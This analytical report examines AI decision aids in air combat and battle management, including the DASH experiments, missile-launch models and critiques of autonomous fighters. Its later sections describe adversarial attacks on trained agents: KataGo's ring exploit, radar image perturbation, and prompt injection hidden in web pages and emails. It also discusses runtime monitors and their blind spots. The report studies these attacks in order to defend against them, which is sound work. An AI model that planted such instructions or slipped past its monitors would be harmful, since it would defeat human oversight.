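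The aircraft's computer can find the distances by simulating missile flights throughout the engagement. More often, engineers run the simulations beforehand and store the results in a table, and the computer estimates the values between entries. A table with eight inputs and ten possible values for each would need 100 million entries, and adding two more inputs to describe how the target turns would raise that to 10 billion. A trained model avoids the need for such a large table by learning a formula that fits the simulated results.

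The Brazilian team's model, PoKER, estimates the probability of destroying the target. The team simulated launches of a radar-guided missile at a target that might turn hard after a delay, and recorded how far the missile missed by. A model of the warhead converted each miss distance into a probability of destroying the target. The team then trained programs to predict that probability from the conditions at launch, taking into account how sharply the target might turn and how long its pilot might wait.

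The target's behaviour can greatly change the chance of a kill, even with the same missile and launch range. Suppose a missile has a 90% chance of a kill if the target flies straight on, 60% if it turns late and 20% if it turns early (again, invented figures). If the chances of these reactions are 20%, 30% and 50%, the overall chance of a kill is 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 46%. If the target is less alert and the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall chance rises to 67%.

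Checking such a model against more simulated launches only measures how well it reproduces the simulator. A model that reproduced the simulator perfectly would also reproduce any mistake in the simulated missile. Outsiders can't check the simulated missile for mistakes, because the team restricts access to it for reasons of confidentiality and national sovereignty.

In their work on F-16 agents, Dantas and colleagues also tested a related task, predicting what a pilot will do. They trained networks on 30 recordings of a Brazilian pilot making the same simulated ground attack. When the networks had his aircraft's speeds and accelerations as well as basic instrument readings, the best one accounted for 97% of the variation in his control movements. With only the basic readings, the same network accounted for 67%, and a simpler one that ignored earlier moments accounted for 32%. The pilot was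 repeating a planned manoeuvre from the same starting point, so an enemy seen only on radar and trying to be unpredictable would surely be harder to predict.

### Training several aircraft in layers

Software that controls several aircraft usually has layers, because steering, choosing a manoeuvre and choosing a target happen at different speeds. A program that had to learn all three from wins and losses alone would spend most of its training learning to fly. One solution is Selmonaj and colleagues' "commander" program, which switches between separately trained ways of flying.

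The F-16 agents of Dantas and colleagues were arranged differently. Their hand-written rules formed a ranked structure called a behaviour tree, and the learned program replaced only the branch for engaging the enemy. It held each direction and speed for about five seconds, so that it followed through on a manoeuvre instead of constantly switching. Ordinary flight software did the steering, and a more urgent rule could end the engagement at any time. This arrangement lets engineers still read and test most of the rules.

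The researchers first trained only the flight leader, then trained both aircraft using one shared program. The best training method settled on good tactics sooner with the shared program, after a little over six hours per run, even though sharing should have made the task harder.

The score measured the position of the whole team. For each pairing of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, the program took how many degrees the enemy's nose pointed away from the friendly aircraft, subtracted how many degrees the friendly aircraft's nose pointed away from the enemy, and divided the result by 180. If the friendly aircraft points straight at an enemy that is facing 90 degrees away, the pairing scores 0.5. If they face each other, it scores zero. The program averaged all four pairings, so if the leader scored 0.5 against both enemies and the wingman scored −0.5 against both, the team scored zero. In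 early trials with individual rewards, the aircraft had pursued conflicting goals and left gaps in the formation.

The learned program did not control when to fire, but the researchers plan to add the probability of a kill to its reward, which would bring it closer to the launch decision. They also want to train it against opponents that adapt.

### What knowing the enemy's purpose is worth

The launch example can show how much improving each part of the decision would help. Suppose the pilot thinks the enemy is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious. His best option is to wait until 50 kilometres to fire, which scores about 0.30 on average. If he knew which kind of enemy he was facing, he could fire immediately at the aggressive one and wait until 40 kilometres for the cautious one, for an average of about 0.42. Knowing the enemy's purpose would therefore raise his average score by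 about 0.12.

A moderate error in the missile calculation does much less harm. If the software put the chance of a hit at 40 kilometres at 75% instead of 65%, the pilot would wait too long and lose about 0.02. If it put the chance at 55%, his choice would not change and he would lose nothing. Different numbers would change the size of the gap. The calculation would also matter more if the pilot had no idea how far his missile could fly, but existing engagement-zone displays already show him this.

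Software should still do the calculations that follow from physics. It can work out whether the missile will reach the target, when the missile's radar will take over and how long the pilot can wait before turning away. It can do this for four aircraft and all their missiles at once, which is more than most people could manage while flying.

Software can also help with guessing the enemy's purpose, but someone has to supply information about how enemies behave. Suppose the enemy turns towards the pilot, and aggressive enemies do this 80% of the time while cautious ones do it 40%. The chance that this enemy is aggressive rises from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and the pilot should fire immediately. If cautious enemies also make the turn 80% of the time, perhaps to scare patrols away, the turn is no evidence of aggression.

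Air forces could estimate those percentages from past encounters or simulated opponents, but neither is a very reliable guide to a new war. The pilot may have better information that the software lacks. He might know from the morning's briefing that fighters from this base have turned back at the same line every day for a month. That would be a reason to wait, unless the enemy flew those patrols to make him expect the fighters to turn back again.

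## Planning the air battle

While a pilot deciding when to launch has one missile to think about, a controller, whom the US Air Force calls an air battle manager, may have to divide a dozen aircraft among 20 targets, and more targets can appear before the first plan is ready. Brown explains in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* that air battle managers combine information from across a region, set priorities and direct aircraft in real time to meet the commander's goals.

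The Air Force has broken command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes three of them. The battle manager decides whether something should become a target, then which weapon system would best destroy it, and then what else the attack needs.

### Matching weapons and making plans

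Matching weapons to targets is the narrower task, but each choice affects the others. Suppose a battle manager has two missiles to use against a bomber and its escort. The first missile has a 90% chance of hitting the bomber and an 80% chance of hitting the escort. The second has a 70% chance against the bomber and only 20% against the escort. Sending the first missile at the bomber and the second at the escort gives 0.9 + 0.2, or 1.1 expected hits. Swapping them gives 0.8 + 0.7, or 1.5. But if the commander values the bomber more than three times as highly as the escort, the first assignment is better.

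Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It gets harder when several weapons can go to the same target, because their chances of hitting it can't just be added. If two missiles have chances of 70% and 50%, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − (0.3 × 0.5), or 85%. Ten weapons and ten targets allow 10 billion assignments. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly when there are many weapons and targets. In the newer versions that *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes, the targets' values and the chances of hitting them also change between rounds. Software therefore often produces a good assignment instead of the best one.

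A course of action contains much more than the match. If the match is a bomber with a long-range missile, the plan might also include a refuelling aircraft, jamming, a route around the air defences and a time for each. Even with a good match, the plan can fail because the bomber runs out of fuel.

### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force tests software for these tasks in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while developers watch. The developers then write software to help, and the battle managers try it on similar scenarios.

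A one-week sprint in September 2024 had already tried something like this with courses of action. Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that the organisers looked at speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Completeness meant the software shouldn't overlook good options.

DASH 1, in April 2025, was about deciding what to do with something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and one military team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate. The battle managers always worked without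 the tools first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of a gain this large.

Six companies and a military team took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 wargame about matching weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes tools that gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The lists included Army, Navy and space systems that many of the managers had never had to use. One sergeant said he would normally think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but a satellite might do it without putting a crew at risk.

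The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people, so generating 30 times as many options also meant generating about 30 times as many bad ones. The organisers estimated that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

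### Fast plans with subtle errors

Press coverage of AI planning also mentions an Air Force test in which fast machine plans contained subtle errors. This test was DASH 2, not a separate experiment. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports his warning that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

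Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. The software may also simply have lacked weather data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that the Air Force hadn't provided any in some experiments, and that a person would have considered the weather automatically.

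Claude's account is compatible with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people make flawed plans too. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes makes the software 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference by comparing plans per second. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. These figures may describe different tools or different parts of the task. Even a 16-fold increase in speed would be a large gain if the plans were sound.

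### DASH 3 and the 97% score

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to planning whole courses of action. Six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute to produce plans, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans.

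Ohlund himself supplied many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems. Most of the operators knew air operations but had an hour to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare too. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, but SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior people.

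The operators also had to work with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally used. People and software received the same background of about 20 pages, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had put a lot of work into those pages beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as the guidance and data changed.

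The 97% is also the score of the best of seven tools, and the others' scores don't appear to be public. The top score is likely to overstate that tool's accuracy, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. If all seven were really right 90% of the time, and the Air Force judged 30 plans from each (an invented number), there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool got 29 or 30 right. Luck of this kind might explain a few percentage points, but not a gap of 49 points. The unfamiliar problems could explain much more of it, since experienced staff planning an ordinary air strike on their own systems would surely do better than 48%.

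DASH 3 also gives little evidence that the software had overcome its trouble with weather. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Drawing up courses of action is also just one of the 13 battle-management decisions. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and found it a good starting point, though someone would still need time to complete it.

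### Joining the tools together in 2026

The May 2026 MASH experiment in Las Vegas connected tools for all three decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used tools from three teams, with Air Force software passing data between them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could do five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then.

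Ohlund said early trends in speed matched the previous experiments, but the analysis was unfinished and he gave no accuracy figure. Accuracy is especially important when one tool's output becomes another's input. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios and set problems with no perfect answer. These conditions are closer to real planning, but they make a score like 97% harder to interpret, because competent judges may disagree about which plans are good. No accuracy figures from this experiment appear to be public either.

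### The cost of checking

DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 were invalid. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check the 300 for one problem, about three times as long as the staff took to write three plans. Checking all 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

A battle manager needs only one good plan and perhaps another in reserve, so the software can rank the 300 options and show the top few. If each option had an independent 70% chance of being valid, the top three would include at least one valid option 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Checking all three would take 30 seconds.

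The software's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it ignores cloud, every option that relies on an infrared weapon may fail on the same day, and those options could easily fill the top of the list. It would help if the software had to show options that differ in important ways, such as the best one with an infrared weapon and the best one without.

Automatic checks handle repeated mistakes better. A rule against using infrared weapons in cloud would remove every such option almost instantly. The single fix the DASH 2 organisers had in mind would have cut the 90 bad options to fewer than 30. *PlanningBench* (2026) applies the same idea to planning in general by turning each problem's limits on time and resources into a checklist. For an air battle, the list could cover fuel, missile range and whether two attacks need the same aircraft. But rules only catch mistakes somebody has anticipated,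 and the cloud rule doesn't work without a weather report.

Another language model can also check the plans. In *GRASP* (2026), a model scores each plan from 0 to 100, and the system picks the highest. The paper calls this model unbiased, which seems optimistic, because two models working from the same incomplete briefing can easily miss the same thing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes a more careful approach, with a filter that rejects as many bad answers as it can while keeping the share of good answers it rejects below a set limit. On difficult mathematics problems, human experts had to review 46% fewer bad answers on average than with filters based on voting. The reduction might be smaller for air plans, because whether they work depends on facts outside the plan.

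A simulation can test the whole plan. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes running courses of action through a simulated wargame and showing the commander at which stage each one gained or lost an advantage. Losey reports that the Air Force also intends to use its planning tools for the enemy side in wargames, so staff could try a plan against an enemy plan generated by the tools. Simulating a plan takes longer than checking it against a rule. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), a test of a different planning system, most simulation checks took about two minutes each. At that rate, 300 options would take about ten hours on one computer, or 15 minutes on 40.

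The battle manager can also check a random sample of options, mainly to find out whether the tool is working properly that day. If 30% of the options are bad, a sample of ten will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Checking ten takes less than two minutes and might well have revealed the missing weather data. If only 3% are bad, a sample of ten will miss them all about 74% of the time, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the plan he is about to use is sound.

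These methods still leave work for people. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of checking that gets done: *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*, where *m* is the share that software can do and *c* is the share of the human workload that the available people can cover. At ten seconds each, one battle manager can check 360 of the 6,000 options in an hour, so *c* is 0.06. If software can do 80% of the checking, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 81%. The missing 19% is more serious than its size suggests because all of those checks need a person.

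Ten seconds may be enough to check a weapon match, but a whole course of action also includes a route, fuel needs and timings. The staff took 16 minutes to write their own plans, so they could spend about 95 seconds checking each of Claude's ten before they had used as much time. If each check takes three minutes, they should check no more than five. Human plans need checking too, since more than half of those in DASH 3 failed.

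The checker also has to notice the error, which automation bias makes less likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more with AI answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Showing the cloud forecast beside the name of an infrared weapon would therefore probably help more than a paragraph of reasons. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-management programmes, has suggested starting with narrow uses, where he said operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

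### When the tool plans better than the staff

If a future tool got 97% of its plans right in war, a person checking them could make the results worse. Suppose the reviewer sees 100 plans and rejects two of the three bad ones but also five good ones. If he replaces all seven with his own plans, 48% of which are valid, about 95 of the 100 will be valid, fewer than if he had accepted them all. If he takes the software's next suggestion each time instead, and 97% of those are valid, the total rises to about 99. A good reviewer of such a tool would therefore ask for another plan more often than he wrote his own.

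Ohlund expects people to move in this direction. He told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps create the options, while a human on the loop makes final decisions after the computer has sorted and ranked the options. Both are in the loop in the usual sense, because the machine still waits for approval. But the human on the loop has much less influence over the options, so the decisions left to that person need to be the important ones.

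One of those is the aim. In the example with the bomber and its escort, the best assignment depended on whether the bomber was worth three times as much as the escort, which no calculation about missiles could settle. The DASH 2 tools could rank options by the commander's intent only after a commander had stated it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point that even perfect checking doesn't remove the work of specifying what one wants. For example, an order to stop a radar aircraft from directing enemy fighters could mean shooting it down, jamming it or driving it away for two hours, and each calls for a different plan.

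People also have to decide how much risk the aim is worth. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of success and loses two aircraft on average, while another has a 70% chance and loses 0.3. The first plan loses 1.7 more aircraft for a 0.2 higher probability of success, so it is better only if success is worth more than 8.5 aircraft (1.7 ÷ 0.2). Software can calculate that threshold, but a commander has to decide whether the target is worth that many aircraft and their crews, and whether the force will need them more tomorrow. Battle managers often can't make this choice. Ohlund pointed out that they have no authority to order space or cyber attacks, so they prepare options for a general.

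The battle manager's hardest job may be noticing a wrong premise. In DASH 3, the software worked from a briefing package. If such a package listed a refuelling aircraft that had broken down that morning, every plan that relied on the aircraft would fail, even if the plan had passed all the automatic checks. Simulation may not expose a wrong premise either. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, the system mistranslated one requirement, and the simulation then spent 129 seconds testing the result. The battle manager can't recheck every fact in the package, but he can look for the ones that most of the top plans depend on. If eight of the top ten plans need the same refuelling aircraft, he should call its crew before he compares the plans.

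## Uncertain information, unfamiliar situations and deception

Some of what a pilot's displays show during a fight will be wrong, and the pilot has fewer ways to check it than a battle manager, who can call the refuelling crew if a briefing seems doubtful. Browne and colleagues, all Air Force officers, base the strongest published case for keeping people central to air combat on this problem.

They objected to planning a future air force around aircraft that fight largely by themselves, but not to research or to computers that help pilots. In their view, such aircraft should stay in development until they had coped with poor information, limited training data and enemy deception, and the Air Force should buy only enough CCAs for experiments. The Air Force has since signed production contracts for the first models.

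### The three arguments

1. An aircraft that fights by itself has to work out what is around it. Machines still get this wrong on city streets, and a battle is much harder to make sense of. **Thus:** nobody should yet rely on a machine to make sense of a battle.
2. Trained software does badly in conditions unlike its training. Nobody can record or fully simulate a future war in peacetime. **Thus:** the software will make serious mistakes in that war.
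3. Simple tricks can fool trained software, which often reports high confidence in its wrong answer. An enemy will look for such tricks. **Thus:** putting the software in control adds a serious risk, which Air Force plans have ignored.

All three conclusions could be true without favouring pilots, because people also misread displays, train in peacetime and fall for tricks. The case for pilots depends on the further premise that people handle these problems better than AI does. Browne and colleagues clearly believe this, but they cite no study of pilots to support it.

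They also call the problems "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles". Examples of failure alone can't establish that, since engineers may later fix the problems.

### When the sensors disagree

Suppose a fighter's radar shows an aircraft 60 kilometres ahead, and a data link from a radar aircraft shows an aircraft 4 kilometres to the left of that position. There may be two aircraft, or the display may be showing one aircraft twice. If the data-link report is ten seconds old, the aircraft could have flown 3 kilometres since. If each radar can also be a kilometre out, a single aircraft could appear as two up to 5 kilometres apart, so the 4-kilometre gap alone doesn't show whether there are one or two.

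The software can wrongly merge the tracks of two aircraft, which removes an enemy from the display, or keep two tracks for one aircraft, which shows the pilot a phantom. Merging tracks across a wider gap removes more phantoms but hides more real aircraft, and a faster processor doesn't change that. The War Zone points out that the tracks of a friendly and an enemy fighter can also merge at very close range.

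When two tracks might be the same aircraft, it often helps to wait. If both turn left at the same moment, there is probably only one aircraft. Software is good at this sort of comparison and can make it for 30 tracks at once. It is less clear whether software can notice that the data link has been unreliable all morning, or that the enemy wants the pilot to see two aircraft.

Browne and colleagues' argument that adding more sensors can't make up for poor quality is true only if the sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose three sensors each identify a contact correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three depend on the same faulty track, the figure stays at 80%.

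Since the article came out, the X-62A has intercepted a real jet using its own infrared sensor, and Centaur has flown against a real Gripen with the outside data switched off. These tests make the first argument weaker than it was in 2025, but each involved only one opponent, and nobody was trying to create large numbers of false tracks.

### Driverless cars

Browne and colleagues described a pattern in which a machine succeeds in a controlled setting, people make bold predictions, and progress stalls when the machine is used in the real world. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011 but never contributed much to medical diagnosis, and IBM sold the health business at a large loss. Their closest comparison was driverless cars, on which firms had spent more than $100 billion since 2010. The four officers wrote that companies like Waymo had still not successfully deployed fully autonomous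 vehicles, and they asked how a machine could fight in the air if it couldn't drive a car, as some 16-year-olds can.

That example is out of date. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

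The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had stopped its freeway rides, made corrections and resumed the rides from late July. California then barred the cars from freeways, although nobody had been hurt. Bryan Reimer of MIT also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

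Waymo's record shows that machines can make sense of a messy environment well enough to beat people on average, so self-driving, the article's best example of a stalled field, no longer counts as one. But Waymo had advantages that an air force lacks. A confused car can usually slow down or stop, and remote staff can help it, whereas a fighter can't stop to wait for help and the enemy may be jamming its radio.

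Waymo also has far more practice than an air force. If an odd situation comes up once in 100,000 trips, Waymo's cars would encounter it about five times a week at half a million rides a week, so the engineers would soon hear about it. An air force making 100 flights a week would encounter it about once in 19 years.

A fault that appears once in 100,000 road trips may be tolerable, but an enemy who knew of such a fault in an aircraft could try to trigger it on every flight. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring in war than in traffic.

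### When conditions change

To show how trained software fails in new conditions, Browne and colleagues cite a program that detected breast cancer in medical images. When researchers moved it from one hospital to another, its accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. The researchers had kept everything they thought mattered the same, but the lighting, the patients and the way staff took the images were different.

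Software learns whatever patterns help it get the right answers in training, and some of those patterns may have nothing to do with what it is meant to detect. If one hospital's images of cancer happen to be slightly darker than its other images, a program can do well there partly by measuring darkness. A program that recognises enemy aircraft might similarly depend on how they fly in peacetime.

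It is hard to predict which changes will affect an agent's performance. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to the same support mission in an area of another shape. A human pilot would find the new mission much harder than the new shape.

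Real air combat can't supply much data. Browne and colleagues report that the last two times American pilots shot down crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Artificial data is the obvious substitute, and Dantas and colleagues tested one kind for predicting a pilot's control movements. They started with 30 recorded flights and used a generative program to produce up to 150 more in the same style.

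The artificial flights helped mainly when the software had little information. With only basic instrument readings, the simplest network accounted for 32% of the variation in the pilot's movements, and adding 60 artificial flights raised this to about 46%. With full information, the artificial flights made every network worse. The simplest network's figure fell from 73% to 40% when the researchers added all 150, and the best network's fell from 97% to 94%. This supports the article up to a point, since imitations of 30 flights can't contain much that the originals didn't.

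Simulators can produce data from flights that nobody has flown. What the Have Remy agents learned in varied simulations carried over to a real jet. *BVR Sim* (2026) presents an open simulator in which each aircraft can have its own flight characteristics, weapons and sensors, so an agent needn't practise only against copies of the same fighter.

Browne and colleagues reply that varying the conditions still leaves out whatever nobody thought of. They are right, but how much this matters depends on the task. A simulator can prepare software for the physics of a turning aircraft, which will be the same in the next war. Their argument is strong for the enemy's tactics and the purpose behind a manoeuvre, because these may change.

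The shortage of data affects pilots too. Almost no serving American pilot has shot down a crewed fighter, and pilots prepare for war with exercises and simulators built on the same incomplete intelligence. The article responds that instructors teach wingmen to handle situations they have never seen, whereas software can only rework its training data. The second argument therefore also depends on how well people handle novelty.

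### The Go program that lost to odd play

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. Browne and colleagues wrote, not quite accurately, that amateurs beat it in more than 97% of games by using odd strategies.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo and rewarded only for beating that copy. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs could beat it.

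One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied the games and learned the trick himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone.

In some ways this is worse for machines than the version in the article. The weakness was simple enough for a person to learn and use, and KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of it. They stayed above 99% for most of a typical losing game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

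Such a weakness has been hard to fix even in Go, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One was to have KataGo practise on positions from the attack. Versions trained this way never lost to the original opponent. But after that opponent was trained further, with 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, it won 92% of its games.

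The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same sort of trick.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fault comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never faces a very different opponent. Air-combat agents often train partly against copies of themselves too. The variety in Falco's league of 102 agents may help, but every opponent was still a simulated F-16 flown by software.

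### Whether such tricks would work in the air

The attackers in the Go experiments could run KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy won't normally have a copy of the software in an American fighter, though it might recover one from an uncrewed aircraft that crashes in its territory. Without a copy, the attack is much weaker. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained on KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs. The human expert did better because he understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it.

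Some attacks work even when the attacker doesn't know how the software works. Browne and colleagues cite research in which tiny changes to radar images made software misclassify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64% of the time under these conditions. However, an enemy would need a way to make those changes, and it doesn't usually control the images a radar produces.

RAND, an American research organisation, made this objection more generally in 2022. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from trained software pose less risk to the military than academic research implies, because they require extensive knowledge and are hard to carry out. Cheaper and simpler methods often work better. RAND also found that combining different types of sensor reduces the risk, since a pattern that fools a camera probably won't also fool a radar.

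This is good news about one kind of attack, but decoys and jammers can also fool software, and air forces have used both for decades. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine learning security, argues that each defence counters a particular attack, while an attacker needs to find only one undefended route.

Recent work on language models suggests that restricting which sources can supply the details of an AI agent's actions works better than trying to recognise every trick. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. In tests described in *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker kept rewriting such instructions until they got past whatever detector was in use. The strongest defences restricted sources in this way and didn't look for malicious text.

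An uncrewed wingman could follow a similar rule. For example, it might be allowed to use a data-link message to decide where to search, but not to declare a contact hostile. An enemy who faked the message could misdirect the wingman's search but couldn't make it fire. The drawback is that a genuine message couldn't make it fire either. Nobody has shown that the approach works as well with radar tracks as with text.

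Testers can also look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for situations in which a trained agent plays badly, without training a new opponent each time. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) recommends adversarial testing of this general kind in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the trained software and steps in if it breaks a limit. The X-62A's safety trips worked in a similar way. But a monitor that checks height and distance won't detect that the software is chasing a decoy, because the aircraft can do so without breaking either limit.

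### Software that reports its own doubts

Browne and colleagues consider it "distinctly human" to recognise that one doesn't understand a situation and look for more information. Software can do part of this. It can attach a probability to each answer, and engineers can program it to request human input, or turn away, when the probability is low.

The probability is useful only if it is accurate. If a program reports 80% confidence in each of 100 cases, it should be right in about 80 of them. Testers can check this, but only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose a program always reports 99% confidence and is right in 99% of ordinary fights. If the enemy finds a trick that makes it wrong every time and uses it in 20 fights out of 100, the program will be right in only about 79 of the 100 while still reporting 99% confidence. KataGo's estimates failed in much the same way.

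Engineers sometimes train several programs separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This should catch some errors, but the programs can also agree on a wrong answer. People have used the same ring trick to beat several Go programs from different developers, so those programs seem to share the blind spot.

*Search* suggests judging how far to trust an agent by the situation it will face rather than by its confidence in its answer. Before a mission, operators would compare the conditions the agent is likely to meet that day, including the quality of the sensor data, with those it met in training. They would also have a map of how reliable it had been at different tasks in the simulator. An agent trained only with clear radar data would then get less freedom on a day of heavy jamming, however confident it was. This seems more promising than relying on the agent's own confidence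 figure, though it can't warn operators of a deception that makes conditions look normal.

*Ready, Fire, Aim* appears to have no direct published reply, and Search doesn't mention it. His experience supports both sides. When he first flew a CCA with its autonomy software in control, it only had to hold a height and speed and stay inside an area on a map, but it still made an inappropriate turn. He stepped in and gave it a heading the team had planned beforehand. Yet he thinks operators shouldn't assume every surprise is a fault, because an agent that never surprises anyone is little better than a remote-controlled drone. Operators would have to tell a clever move from a mistake, possibly in the middle of a fight.

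### Whether pilots do better

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next. Browne and colleagues' most important claim about it is that a good pilot can tell when his own understanding of the situation is unreliable.

If they are right, this could matter more than average accuracy. Suppose a pilot correctly identifies what is happening in 70% of cases. In half of the cases he feels sure and is right 95% of the time, and in the other half he feels unsure and is right 45% of the time. Software is right in 80% of cases but is equally confident in all of them. If each attacks only when confident, the pilot attacks in half of the cases and is wrong in 5% of those, while the software attacks in every case and is wrong in 20%. The software is right more often overall, but the pilot makes fewer bad attacks, provided he can wait when he is unsure.

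Go offers some evidence that people cope better than AI with the unexpected. Novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo's successors needed extensive training and still lost to variations of it. However, pilots often lack the time to think that Go players have.

Evidence from aviation, however, shows that pilots can be confidently wrong. Some of the F-16 pilots who flew working aircraft into the ground presumably misjudged their height or the angle at which they were flying. The pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 believed they were attacking Iraqi helicopters. These cases don't show how often pilots make such mistakes, because nobody counts the times a pilot noticed one and corrected it.

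Unfamiliar situations trouble people as well. Falco beat Banger with an attack that Banger had spent years avoiding, and more than half of the human plans in DASH 3 failed.

More information may not help operators. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December 2026 that their mental load was already "literally overwhelming" them in real time (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). An overwhelmed operator has little attention left to question whether the display is right. DSIAC also lists poor situation awareness among the problems behind friendly-fire incidents with air-defence systems, where people were present partly to catch the machine's mistakes.

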